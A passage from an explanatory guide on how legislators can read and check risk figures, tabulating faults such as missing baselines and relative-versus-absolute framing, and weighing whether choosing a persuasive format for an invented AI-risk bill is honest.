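Before the page goes to a legislator, someone who has not worked on it should read it and explain it back from memory. García Martínez recommends trying out arguments on parliamentary staff, who ask more questions than the legislators they work for and are more open about what they don't understand. A one-sentence summary at the top that includes both absolute risks gives staff something accurate to pass on.

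### Checking someone else's figures

Legislators more often receive figures from people who want a particular result. Many of the faults to look for are familiar from public health, and *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) collects examples. A US panel on preventive medicine gave the benefit of one bowel cancer test as a relative figure, writing that it "reduced the risk of death by 59%", but gave the risk of a perforated bowel as an absolute one, about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Britain's National Health Service wrote that exercise can lower the risk of early death "by up to 30%". About a fifth of the health website claims analysed in the paper used an upper or lower limit in this way.

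The examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | How it shows | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Missing baseline | "The bill cuts the risk by 40%." | What is the risk without the bill? |
| Benefits in relative terms, harms in absolute terms | "It cuts the risk by 40% and refuses only 1 in 100 honest users." | What are the benefit and the harm as counts? |
| Shifting denominators | "The bill cuts the risk from 2 in 100 to 120 in 10,000." | What are both out of 10,000? |
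| Unstated period | "There is a 10% chance of catastrophe." | By when? |
| Median passed off as consensus | "Experts put the risk at 2%." | How many experts, and how far apart were they? |
| Missing condition | "Experts expect a 10% risk", from a forecast that assumes rapid AI progress | What has to happen first, and how likely is that? |
| Upper limit | "It cuts the risk by up to 70%." | What are the middle and lowest estimates? |
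| Total without a rate | "Our filter stopped 3,000 attacks last year." | How many got through? |
| Test result passed off as a risk | "Identity checks stop 60% of attackers." | Was that in a trial, and what could real attackers do next? |
| Too much precision | "The risk is 2.37%." | Would 2% or 3% be just as easy to defend? |
| No evidence passed off as no effect | "There is no evidence that the model helps attackers." | Who looked, and how large an effect could they have missed? |

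The last of these is easy to miss because the statement can be true. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from catching it again. As Brown and de Barra point out, readers could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and found none, or that they had not yet looked.

A single sentence can contain several faults. A campaigner for the invented bill might write: "Experts agree that the bill would cut the risk of a blackout by up to 70%, and just 1 in 100 honest users would face a refusal." Five of the 40 specialists expected no cut, so the experts don't agree. The 70% is the highest individual estimate, and the sentence gives no baseline or period. It also uses a relative figure for the benefit but an absolute one for the harm, and the word "just" makes the harm seem small.

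An opponent might write, "The bill would stop 0.8% of attacks and turn away 1,000 honest researchers." But 0.8 is the reduction in percentage points, and the specialists expect the bill to stop 40% of attacks. The 1,000 could be accurate if 100,000 honest people apply, but the opponent leaves that number out.

A legislator with time for only one question should ask what the risk is with the bill and without it, over the same period. If the speaker can't answer, the speaker's figure is a weak reason to vote for the bill, though the bill may still be good.

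### Choosing a format because it persuades

"Cuts the risk by 40%" would probably win the invented bill more votes than "cuts the risk from 2% to 1.2%". Both statements are true, so a campaigner might see nothing wrong with using only the first.

Brown and de Barra think true statements like this can fall short of honesty, by which they mean reliably not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. Misleading people with a true statement is called paltering. Their example is a car seller who is asked whether a car has had mechanical problems and replies that it drives very smoothly. They suggest that giving only relative figures, or pairing relative benefits with absolute harms, probably misleads people in a similar way.

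Paltering means intentionally misleading people with true statements, and health officials may simply be copying their sources. Leading medical journals, for example, reported benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms about a third of the time. A campaigner who picks the relative figure because trials show that it persuades people doesn't have this excuse.

The usual defense of choosing the format that helps a good cause is that the writer has to choose one and none is neutral. Schneider and colleagues report, for example, that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance.

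This is a fair objection to the claim that one format is purely objective. But it doesn't justify leaving the others out, because a page has room for several.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers another defence, arguing that people can reasonably treat the choice of format as advice. If a doctor emphasises a treatment's benefits, patients may correctly conclude that the doctor recommends it. Legislators can read a campaigner's figures the same way, provided they know who is speaking. Schneider and colleagues suggest asking whether an audience has agreed to be persuaded, and by what means. A legislator who meets a lobbyist has arguably agreed to hear a one-sided argument, but does not expect one from a parliamentary research service, which should not choose formats to win votes.

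The strongest defence of a slanted figure is that it can sometimes leave people with a more accurate belief. Brown and de Barra cite the philosopher Stephen John, who calls this "well-leading". His example is the advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but it may still leave people better informed. An AI campaigner could argue that officials respond too little to the size of a benefit, as the experiments with federal employees suggest, and that a more dramatic format corrects for this.

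This works only if the campaigner knows roughly how worried legislators should be. A health official who promotes vegetables has evidence from many studies. But forecasters of AI risk can differ 200-fold about the same event, so a campaigner who tries to correct a legislator's judgement may only be replacing it with their own. The side-by-side comparisons also made the federal employees more responsive without any slant.

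Adjusting a figure to suit the audience also carries a practical risk, because an adviser who admits to it gives listeners a reason to doubt the next figure, even if that one is a sincere estimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser, said that 60% to 70% of people would need vaccination to stop the virus spreading. He later suggested that he had adjusted the figure to what he thought people were ready to hear.

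A bill usually takes months, which is long enough for legislators to read both the absolute and the relative figures. An emergency might justify more persuasion, since someone who has seconds to take cover from an earthquake can't weigh the evidence.

Campaigners can still argue for a bill, and can lead with the 40% if the two absolute risks are beside it. The same standard applies to their opponents, because saying only that the bill "lowers the risk by less than one percentage point" uses a true figure to make a benefit look smaller than it may be. Each side can ask whether it would accept the same format from the other.
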